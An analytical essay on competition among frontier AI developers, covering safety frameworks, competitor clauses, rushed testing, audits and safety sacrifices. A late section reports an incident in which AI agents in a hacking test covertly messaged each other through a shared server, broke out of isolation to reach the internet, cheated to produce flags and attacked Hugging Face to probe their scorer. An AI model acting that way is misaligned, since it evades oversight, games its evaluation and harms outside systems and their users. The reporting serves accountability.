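A clear lead is unlikely too, since Amodei says that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had one, it could stop delaying once the lead was gone, so with a four-month lead it might wait about four months. Under Appendix A, Anthropic therefore promises roughly what the 2013 race model predicts a self-interested leader would do anyway if it knew the size of its lead. The promise still has some value, because a real leader might be tempted to do less.

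Anthropic is free to do more than its policy requires. It says in the same appendix that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in November 2026 it paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But the policy didn't require that pause and wouldn't stop Anthropic from resuming releases.

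Appendix A may soon be tested in practice. On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, according to a document from the day before, the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, although Anthropic was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about a trend. Since the appendix also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", half of the condition for the leader's duty may already hold. The other half, clear evidence that no competitor is close, is still missing. If AI is doubling Anthropic's speed and not its rivals', that evidence could appear within a year, and Anthropic would then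 have a duty to use its lead for safety.

### What replaced the pause

Anthropic replaced the pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular Risk Reports and some outside review, none of which depends on what rivals do.

The roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". It has met some of them. By April 2026 it had launched research projects on unusually strong security. Another goal was to have an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. This work is useful, but Anthropic doesn't have to hold back a model if it misses a goal.

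Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. In each one it must estimate the absolute level of risk, even if it thinks its own models add little to the danger from other developers' models, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misaligned models in eight claims and lists ways the case could be wrong, for example if the models are better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes.

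Outside review is compulsory when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. The evaluation group METR has already examined the August report's section on automated research, with access to a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, when the threshold is 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed it. The review is a good sign, because an outside group with real access disagreed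 with the company in public, but METR can't make Anthropic act on it.

The policy also sets extra requirements for arguing that a dangerous release is acceptable because rivals are dangerous too. Normally the chief executive and one other officer approve a Risk Report, along with the plans to develop and deploy. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic must also describe its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation.

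This gives the trustees a say over particular models, which the company's legal structure doesn't give them. They could lose it fairly easily, though. The two officers can avoid the procedure by concluding that the risk is low in absolute terms, which makes a comparison unnecessary. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust, even if the trustees disagree.

### A threshold that keeps changing

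Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.1 made it explicit that the company may pause in any circumstances. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, from July, limited access to unredacted Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees. Before that, all staff with regular clearance could read them. Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on December 2.

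The threshold for automated research has changed the most. Until February, one threshold was the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the affirmative case requirement.

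The new threshold was a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, better methods and more computing power normally make a year's AI development equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold increase, or two years' progress in one. Version 3.4 added that AI's help doesn't count if the overall pace is level or slowing. If the pace would have fallen by half without AI tools but the tools kept it steady, Anthropic hasn't crossed its threshold, even though the pace is twice what it would have been without them.

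This has some logic, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But a threshold that a company can move as its models get close to it doesn't restrain the company much. In Anthropic's favour, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. In November it also declared the new threshold met before any released model had crossed it, which it would not have done if it only wanted to keep the threshold out of reach.

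### Was the change a betrayal or an admission?

Williams and Freund were at first unhappy that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, then became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest, weaker promise to one that the company would break. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. They also note that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious. People won't react the same way to a report that calls the risk unacceptably high if the company releases the model anyway.

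Mowshowitz was harsher, arguing that Anthropic had made future agreements between developers harder by breaking promises that people had relied on. He did give the company credit for announcing the change openly.

The best criticism may be the more modest one that Anthropic could have made some smaller promises. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability. Neither promise would have made it lose the lead. A collective action problem is a reason to drop promises that are ruinous to keep alone, but it doesn't explain why a company makes so few promises that it could keep without falling behind.

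### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps the company's main safety promises but includes an exception to them. OpenAI may deploy a model with "High" capability in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a stricter standard, though OpenAI decides what that standard is and when it has met it.

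The exception applies if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, on four conditions:

- It rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has actually changed.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It assesses that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its own safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's.

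On paper, this restrains OpenAI more than Appendix A restrains Anthropic. The rival must already have released something, so OpenAI can't cite fears about what the rival might do next. The public acknowledgement would let outsiders argue about the decision. The main weakness is that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

Nobody has reported OpenAI using the clause, and any use that followed the rules would be public. But the clause may not last. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and its Astra model had come close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*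 announced that Astra had become the first model to reach that level, and still applied the existing framework.

Constantin also reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. A rival that didn't monitor its models would save that money, which could already create the kind of pressure the clause was written for.

Developers measure danger differently, which makes it difficult to compare how careful they are. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is reached when the rate of progress doubles. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or progress fast enough, for several months, to produce a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024. If AI tripled the pace at both companies, Anthropic would be past its threshold while OpenAI could still be below its own, and each might believe it was the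 more careful one.

### OpenAI's pledge to help a rival

By contrast, OpenAI pledged in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with a rival project that nears AGI first and to help it, but only if that project is safety-conscious.

In the 2013 model's terms, such a pledge lowers enmity, because a company that would join the winner loses less by coming second. If every developer believed in the pledge, they would all have less reason to cut safety, and each would have a reason to look careful enough to deserve help. But the pledge depends on one project being clearly in front. With three companies a few months apart, each can say it expects to get there first. OpenAI would also have to declare that a competitor such as Anthropic was the safety-conscious project it had in mind, and no outside body can make that decision for it.

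OpenAI may also have dropped the pledge. The principles it published in April 2026 omit it, and in June OpenAI (2026) said that five core principles guide its work, starting with "democratization". That principle doesn't fit well with a plan for the leading companies to combine behind one project.

New principles don't by themselves cancel an older promise, so the pledge may still formally be in force. The duty to put the mission first on safety, from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, supports the pledge only indirectly, because the directors could argue in good faith that staying in the race serves the mission better than helping Anthropic would. It would be unwise to count on the pledge unless OpenAI publicly reaffirms it.

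### How other frameworks treat rivals

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they protect society much less if only one company adopts them. Whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend on whether others do. Anthropic adopted similar reasoning a year later.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, includes the comparison with rivals in its definition of the highest risk level, which a model reaches only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already enables the same attack, Meta's model may not meet that definition, so a careless rival could reduce Meta's duties under the framework without Meta having to announce any change.

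xAI used fixed numbers in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. In tests, for example, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Such a limit doesn't move when a rival becomes careless, but it can still be lax. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

Developers revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

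| Framework | What a less careful rival changes | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic**, July 2026 | Anthropic has no duty to delay in a close race | It keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons |
| **OpenAI**, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its requirements | It must announce this and stay more protective than the rival |
| **Google DeepMind**, February 2025 | Google DeepMind may not adopt some safeguards | Its own judgment |
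| **Meta**, February 2025 | A dangerous model may no longer count as uniquely dangerous | Its own judgment |
| **xAI**, August 2025 | The numerical limits stay the same | xAI can revise the numbers |

### Does a careless rival excuse a developer?

Anthropic still makes the replacement argument. In June 2026 it warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). How well this argument works depends on the danger.

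Suppose a rival's unguarded model creates a 2% chance that criminals will carry out a major attack. If a second developer removes the safeguards from an equally capable model, the chance may rise only to 2.1%, because the criminals already have a comparable model. A competitor clause makes some sense in this case, since the second developer's safeguards annoy its customers and add almost no protection.

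A rival's carelessness is a poor excuse for going ahead when the danger is losing control of an AI, because each developer's system adds its own risk. Yet Appendix A covers systems that could automate AI research, and loss of control is one of their main dangers. To justify going ahead with these systems, Anthropic has to show that its presence makes rivals safer or keeps a worse developer out of the lead.

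Even for criminal misuse, the argument fails when every developer uses it. If five developers all offer unguarded models, each can truthfully say that restoring its own safeguards would achieve almost nothing, because criminals could use the other four. But if all five restored them, most of the danger would disappear. Mowshowitz wrote of Anthropic in October that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". A developer that compares itself only with its rivals can't tell whether it is in that position.

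Competitor clauses could in theory make rivals more careful. If a company knows that others will match any cut in safety within weeks, the cut won't win it a lasting advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, a similar threat to resume racing keeps both of them pacing. The threat works only if the rival knows about it in advance and expects the others to return to their old standards once it returns to its own. OpenAI's public acknowledgement would help with the first condition, but to meet the second, OpenAI would also need to promise to restore its safeguards once the rival improved.

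A developer could also commit to a limited pause, such as delaying a dangerous model for up to three months whatever its rivals do. Anthropic had $122bn in cash and short-term investments before its share sale, so it would lose customers and perhaps its lead during a pause of that length, but its ability to do safety research would barely suffer. A time limit would also address the objection that one company can't build some safeguards alone, because the pause would end even without them.

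### How three standards can fall together

A hypothetical example shows how competitor clauses can affect an industry. Three developers, Alpha, Beta and Gamma, filter out dangerous requests. In tests, Alpha blocks 90% of them, Beta 80% and Gamma 60%. Gamma believes that customers prefer a less restrictive model, so it always wants its block rate to be at least 10 percentage points below each competitor's. Alpha and Beta have competitor clauses and lower their standards as far as those clauses allow.

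In each round, Alpha and Beta respond to Gamma, and then Gamma responds to them. The table shows the percentage that each blocks at the end of the round under three possible clauses.

| Round | May match Gamma: Alpha and Beta | Gamma | Must stay 5 points above Gamma: Alpha and Beta | Gamma | May never go below 70%: Alpha and Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 65 | 55 | 70 | 60 |
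| 2 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 55 | 45 | 70 | 60 |
| 4 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 60 |

If Alpha and Beta may match Gamma, all three standards end up falling by 10 points a round. If they must stay 5 points above it, the standards fall by only 5 points a round, because Gamma already has half the advantage it wants. In general, the fall per round is 10 points minus the required margin, so a margin of 10 would stop it. OpenAI's condition that it stay "more protective" doesn't specify a margin, so a lead of one point would satisfy it, and the standards would fall by 9 points a round.

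OpenAI's condition on overall risk might stop the fall sooner, but only if Beta compared each new standard with its original one, rather than with the one from the round before. A cut of 5 points may not look like a meaningful increase in risk, but after four rounds under the middle rule, Beta lets through 50% of dangerous requests, up from 20% at the start.

A fixed minimum of 70% stops the fall even though Gamma never agreed to it, because Gamma is content at 60%. This works only if Alpha and Beta both keep to the minimum. If Beta held at 70% while Alpha was free to match Gamma, Alpha and Gamma would keep falling.

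Real companies don't respond this mechanically, and Gamma could be wrong about what customers want. Safety standards can also rise across companies. If Gamma invented a cheap filter that blocked 95% of dangerous requests, a developer with Anthropic's duty to match better safeguards would have to make a serious effort to adopt something as good. But that duty covers only measures that cost about the same or less, and it doesn't require a delay. A cheap filter could therefore spread throughout the industry while no company felt obliged to test for three more months.

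## Have developers cut safety work to keep up?

Thorough testing delays a model's release, so a race should put more pressure on testing than on almost any other safety work. Since 2023, employees, journalists and regulators have accused several developers of cutting testing short. Some of these accusations show only that a company was careless, which can happen without competition.

### What would count as evidence?

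To show that a developer cut safety work to keep up, a case should pass three tests:

- The developer shortened or skipped a safety step that it normally took or had promised to take.
- A particular rival's move, close in time, gave it a reason to hurry.
- A document or a person with inside knowledge connects the two.

Anyone who accuses a developer of cutting safety work to keep up can nearly always find a rival's move to cite. If a developer has four main rivals and each releases five notable models a year at random times, there is a 78% chance that at least one release falls within two weeks of any given date. The third test therefore matters most.

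Google's response to ChatGPT passes all three tests. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In January 2023, The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI, and planned a "green lane" to speed up its reviews of possible harm. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March. Bloomberg then reported that the manager responsible for those reviews had overruled members of her team who thought Bard wasn't ready. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in their assessment and added further risks, and Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment. The main dangers were false and offensive answers, so not much was at stake. Still, within about two months, a rival's product had led a very large company to change how it reviewed its own products.

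### One week to test GPT-4o

The strongest case against OpenAI concerns GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024. The model was its first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, but staff had only one week to test it for catastrophic risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises a Washington Post investigation in which three people said the safety team felt pressure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began.

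GPT-4o launched on May 13, one day before Google's annual developer conference. That September, The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to show the model before Google's event. If the Journal's anonymous sources are right, the case passes all three tests.

OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but that it hadn't cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. OpenAI also says that more than 70 outside experts helped to assess the model's risks. But a member of its preparedness team acknowledged that the schedule had compressed the tests, said it was "just not the best way to do it" and added that the team was rethinking its approach, as Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reports. Both sides agree that the team was short of time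 but disagree about whether the tests suffered.

The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, according to the Sun Journal. The shortened tests therefore probably added little danger. The employees were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought the first time it mattered.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to examine o3, its newest reasoning model, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to the sources cited in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester, who called the change reckless and said "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". METR, which tested o3 before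 its release, wrote publicly that it had done its testing in a relatively short time.

OpenAI's testing time would probably have shrunk even without a race. The company told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, which must be part of the explanation. Using GPT-4 as the baseline also makes the decline look larger, because OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, when no competitor sold anything similar and nobody had much practice at testing such a model.

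But automation only helps with dangers that somebody has already thought to test for. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing, and a review of a few days would have missed them. The case passes the three tests, but less clearly than GPT-4o does, because the link to rivals depends on how the sources interpreted their leaders' motives, and nobody tied the schedule to a particular event.

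A developer can also override testers' doubts for commercial reasons when it isn't responding to a rival. Later that April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company later said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because users in trials liked it. It called this the wrong decision.

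### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually publish a safety report, called a system card or model card, describing how they tested a new model and what they found. In 2025, developers released several important models without one.

| Model | Release | Safety report | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** (Google) | March 25 | April 16 | The release was experimental |
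| **GPT-4.1** (OpenAI) | April 14 | None | It wasn't a frontier model |
| **Grok 4** (xAI) | July 9 | August 20 | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

OpenAI had also taken 12 weeks to publish its report on GPT-4o.

OpenAI and Google had promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish such reports. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the promises covered only models more powerful overall than the existing best. This limit supports OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1, since OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models. It doesn't help Google, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's best model and the public could use the experimental version. xAI hadn't made the White House promises, but it had agreed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to be open about how it handled severe risks.

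A company may have run the tests even if its report is missing, but outsiders can't check them while people are already using the model. These cases are weak evidence that companies cut safety work to keep up. Hurry might explain why a report came after the launch, but it doesn't explain why the report then took three or six weeks, and no insider has connected the delays to a rival. The companies may simply have treated the reports as paperwork that could wait.

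### The 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to "superalignment", research on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later, both leaders of the new team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power.

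OpenAI told US senators that summer that the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company. The original announcement partly supports this, because it said many teams would contribute. But it promised the computing power for superalignment, and safety work in general includes a lot that OpenAI would have done anyway, such as filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because spread evenly over four years it came to 5% a year of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company's computing power then tripled, the team's yearly share would have been under 2% of the new total. If OpenAI refused even that, it was giving safety research a very low priority. OpenAI didn't publish the figures that would show whether it did, and the people who described the refusals to Fortune were anonymous.

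In this case, which involves no particular rival, the superalignment team was competing for computing power with OpenAI's own products and research. Even a company with no rivals has to decide how to divide its computing power.

### What resignations can show

Leike resigned days after the launch of GPT-4o and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* adds that Leike had disagreed with the company's leaders over its safety strategy. Leike was well placed to know the facts, but he joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month.

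Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, blamed the race, telling The New York Times that the company was "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI. His testimony deserves extra weight because he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he thought this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would let former staff keep their shares, and told the Times that it was proud of its safety record.

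Anthropic has had a similar departure. Mrinank Sharma, who led a research team on safeguards, left in February 2026 and wrote to colleagues that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Anthropic said he hadn't been in charge of its broader safeguards.

These statements partly meet the third test because they come from people with inside knowledge. But Kokotajlo and Sharma didn't name any safety test that their employers had dropped, and Leike's complaint was mainly about products and resources. Unhappy employees are also more likely to leave and speak out. Resignations are most useful as support for a case that already includes dates and decisions, as Leike's is for GPT-4o.

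### What the audits measure

Journalists look for cases that look bad. Audits ask the same questions of every company, including those that nobody has complained about.

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises that companies made to the White House into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI had the highest score, and Apple had the lowest at 13%.

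The scores fit the idea that companies keep the promises that help them sell. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. The average score for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe, and others barely develop models of their own.

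The study can't detect rushed testing because it gave credit for any published step in the right direction, even when a company also did the opposite. OpenAI therefore came first for a period that includes the rushed testing of GPT-4o. However, OpenAI did not get the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which went only to Google and the start-up Inflection.

The promises made in Seoul are easier to check, because all 20 signatories agreed to publish a safety framework. Eight hadn't done so by late 2025, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve existing frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company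 Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve companies would have scored 54%. Each of those practices comes from a company that adopted it and is still competing, so rivalry can't fully excuse the others for leaving it out, though adopting all of them at once would cost more. Stelling and colleagues scored only what the documents promise, so a company could score well without following its own framework.

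The most recent audit is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). A panel of outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. The table lists the index's results for the five American developers next to their White House scores.

| | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 80% | C+ (2.66 out of 4) |
| **OpenAI** | 83% | C (2.28) |
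| **Google** | 77% | C (2.01) |
| **Meta** | 67% | Fourth place |
| **xAI** | Not a signatory | F, seventh place |

DeepSeek and the French company Mistral also failed. The panel said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The three companies that failed are all behind the leaders. This roughly fits the 2013 race model, in which weak teams cut safety most. But a smaller company also has fewer people to run tests and write reports, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while it was trying to catch up.

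The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so it isn't a neutral observer, although the panel does the grading. It also wants the index to pressure companies that may be tempted to choose profit over safety because of competition. The grades combine testing with governance and transparency, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

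None of these audits tests whether a company becomes less careful when a rival gets closer. The index comes out twice a year, so researchers could eventually compare changes in each company's grade with changes in its distance from the lead. With nine companies and a few editions, they would still have very little data.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious failure so far happened inside OpenAI in July 2026, during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each AI agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, on isolated virtual computers without internet access. But they could all install software from the same internal server, and they discovered they could leave each other messages by creating folders on it. They also used flaws in the server to reach the internet.

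METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce their flags by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so they gained nothing from the attack.

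Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and could read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

OpenAI had safeguards that would probably have prevented its agents from breaking into Hugging Face, but it hadn't switched them on. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it didn't apply all of its public products' protections to internal tests because it wanted to learn what its models could do. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, which already covered many training runs and most of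 its internal coding agents, but not this test. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

The June 27 alert, after which staff let the test continue, followed an earlier warning. In late May, one team had seen agents using the internet without permission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The managers who responded to the server crash in early July still didn't know about the message board.

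### Was haste to blame?

No public evidence so far ties the attack on Hugging Face to haste. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention time pressure or explain why the monitors weren't running. The model that drove the attack was for internal research only, so there was no launch date to meet. But OpenAI restarted the tests soon after the crash, and it had a reason to save money on monitoring. Both facts are consistent with a company that was in a hurry or one that didn't understand the danger.

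METR can't settle whether people let the agents continue out of haste, because its review didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs. It did learn a great deal about why the agents behaved as they did. Its team spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment apart from about $400,000 of free computing credits for experiments. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but METR says its report notes any removals that were important to the conclusions.

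On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", which means it thinks they are true but hasn't yet proved them. Where the complaint introduces its allegation about culture, it doesn't cite any internal message about a deadline or any move by a rival.

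California's case on poor safeguards is stronger, because much of it rests on OpenAI's own admissions. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state also says that OpenAI broke its internal policies and answered subpoenas mostly with material already public.

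The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. But courts can count violations in other ways, and the state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations, as well as court orders requiring OpenAI to change how it works.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesman said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The problem is widespread. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during tests, and METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major companies, according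 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was uniquely reckless, but competition could still have contributed to the problem, since all of these companies are in the race.

### Weighing the other explanations

The cases differ a lot in how well they support the charge.

| Case | Tests passed | Link to a rival | Best other explanation |
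|---|---|---|---|
| **Google's Bard**, 2023 | 3 | Internal presentation | A limited release would reveal faults safely |
| **GPT-4o tests**, 2024 | 3 | Anonymous insiders | Staff expected the model to pass |
| **o3 tests**, 2025 | 3, the last two weakly | Insiders' view of the motive | Automated tests are quicker |
| **Late safety reports**, 2025 | 1 | None | Reports had a low priority |
| **Superalignment computing power**, 2023–24 | 1, disputed | None | OpenAI wanted the computers for other work |
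| **Hugging Face attack**, 2026 | 1 | None | Bad management |

Automation explains some of the fall in testing time after GPT-4, but not the week in May 2024 when, according to OpenAI's own preparedness team, the launch date put its work under time pressure. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's testing has improved since then. The Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment in its July 2026 index, citing a broader set of tests and more varied outside testers. OpenAI would be unlikely to earn that ranking if it were steadily abandoning tests to save time.

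The argument that the risks turned out to be lower than people feared is strongest for GPT-4o, which hasn't caused a catastrophe. It would be stronger still if OpenAI had run the full tests first and then shortened them for similar models. By shortening them the first time, OpenAI relied on an expectation of low risk that the tests were meant to check. The argument fails in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI underestimated what its agents could do.

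Bad management is the best explanation now known for the Hugging Face attack. The security research firm IANS reads it this way in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), which points to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI had the right tools and several warnings, but the people who saw the warnings didn't tell the people who could have acted on them.

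Bad management and haste can go together, though. A company that starts tens of thousands of agents at once and trains several new models in the same two months leaves its staff little time to follow up a strange alert. To separate the two, we would need to know what the staff on duty on June 27 thought would happen if they stopped the test. If they believed that stopping would delay the next model and annoy their managers, competition probably played a part. If they merely thought the alert was harmless, OpenAI might have made the same mistake without any rivals. California's lawyers can now ask for the messages from that day.

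## Have developers given up speed or money for safety?

Developers have also held back on several occasions. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead at many points for the sake of its mission, and OpenAI has begun to say something similar about itself. How much we can learn about a developer's priorities from a sacrifice depends on how much it gave up (sales it never expected to make count for little), whether rivals were free to take advantage, and whether it got something in return.

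### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but didn't put it on general sale, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

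Anthropic kept its best model from most paying customers for about two months because it was worried about the model's ability to exploit software flaws. It could afford the delay, since it made an operating profit of $974m that quarter. Rivals could sell to the customers it turned away, but they probably weren't close to matching that ability, so waiting probably cost Anthropic fairly little. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

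Anthropic also gained from the episode. Saying that a product is too dangerous to sell is excellent publicity, and the selected organisations were potential large customers. Limiting access also saves computing power, which Anthropic had to buy at short notice later in the year. But the company promised the participants up to $100m of free use, which makes it less likely that its real aim was to save computing power.

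### What Anthropic gave up in November

On November 30 Amodei announced several steps, and some news reports treated them as one. The best known is that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei calling these "costly delays".

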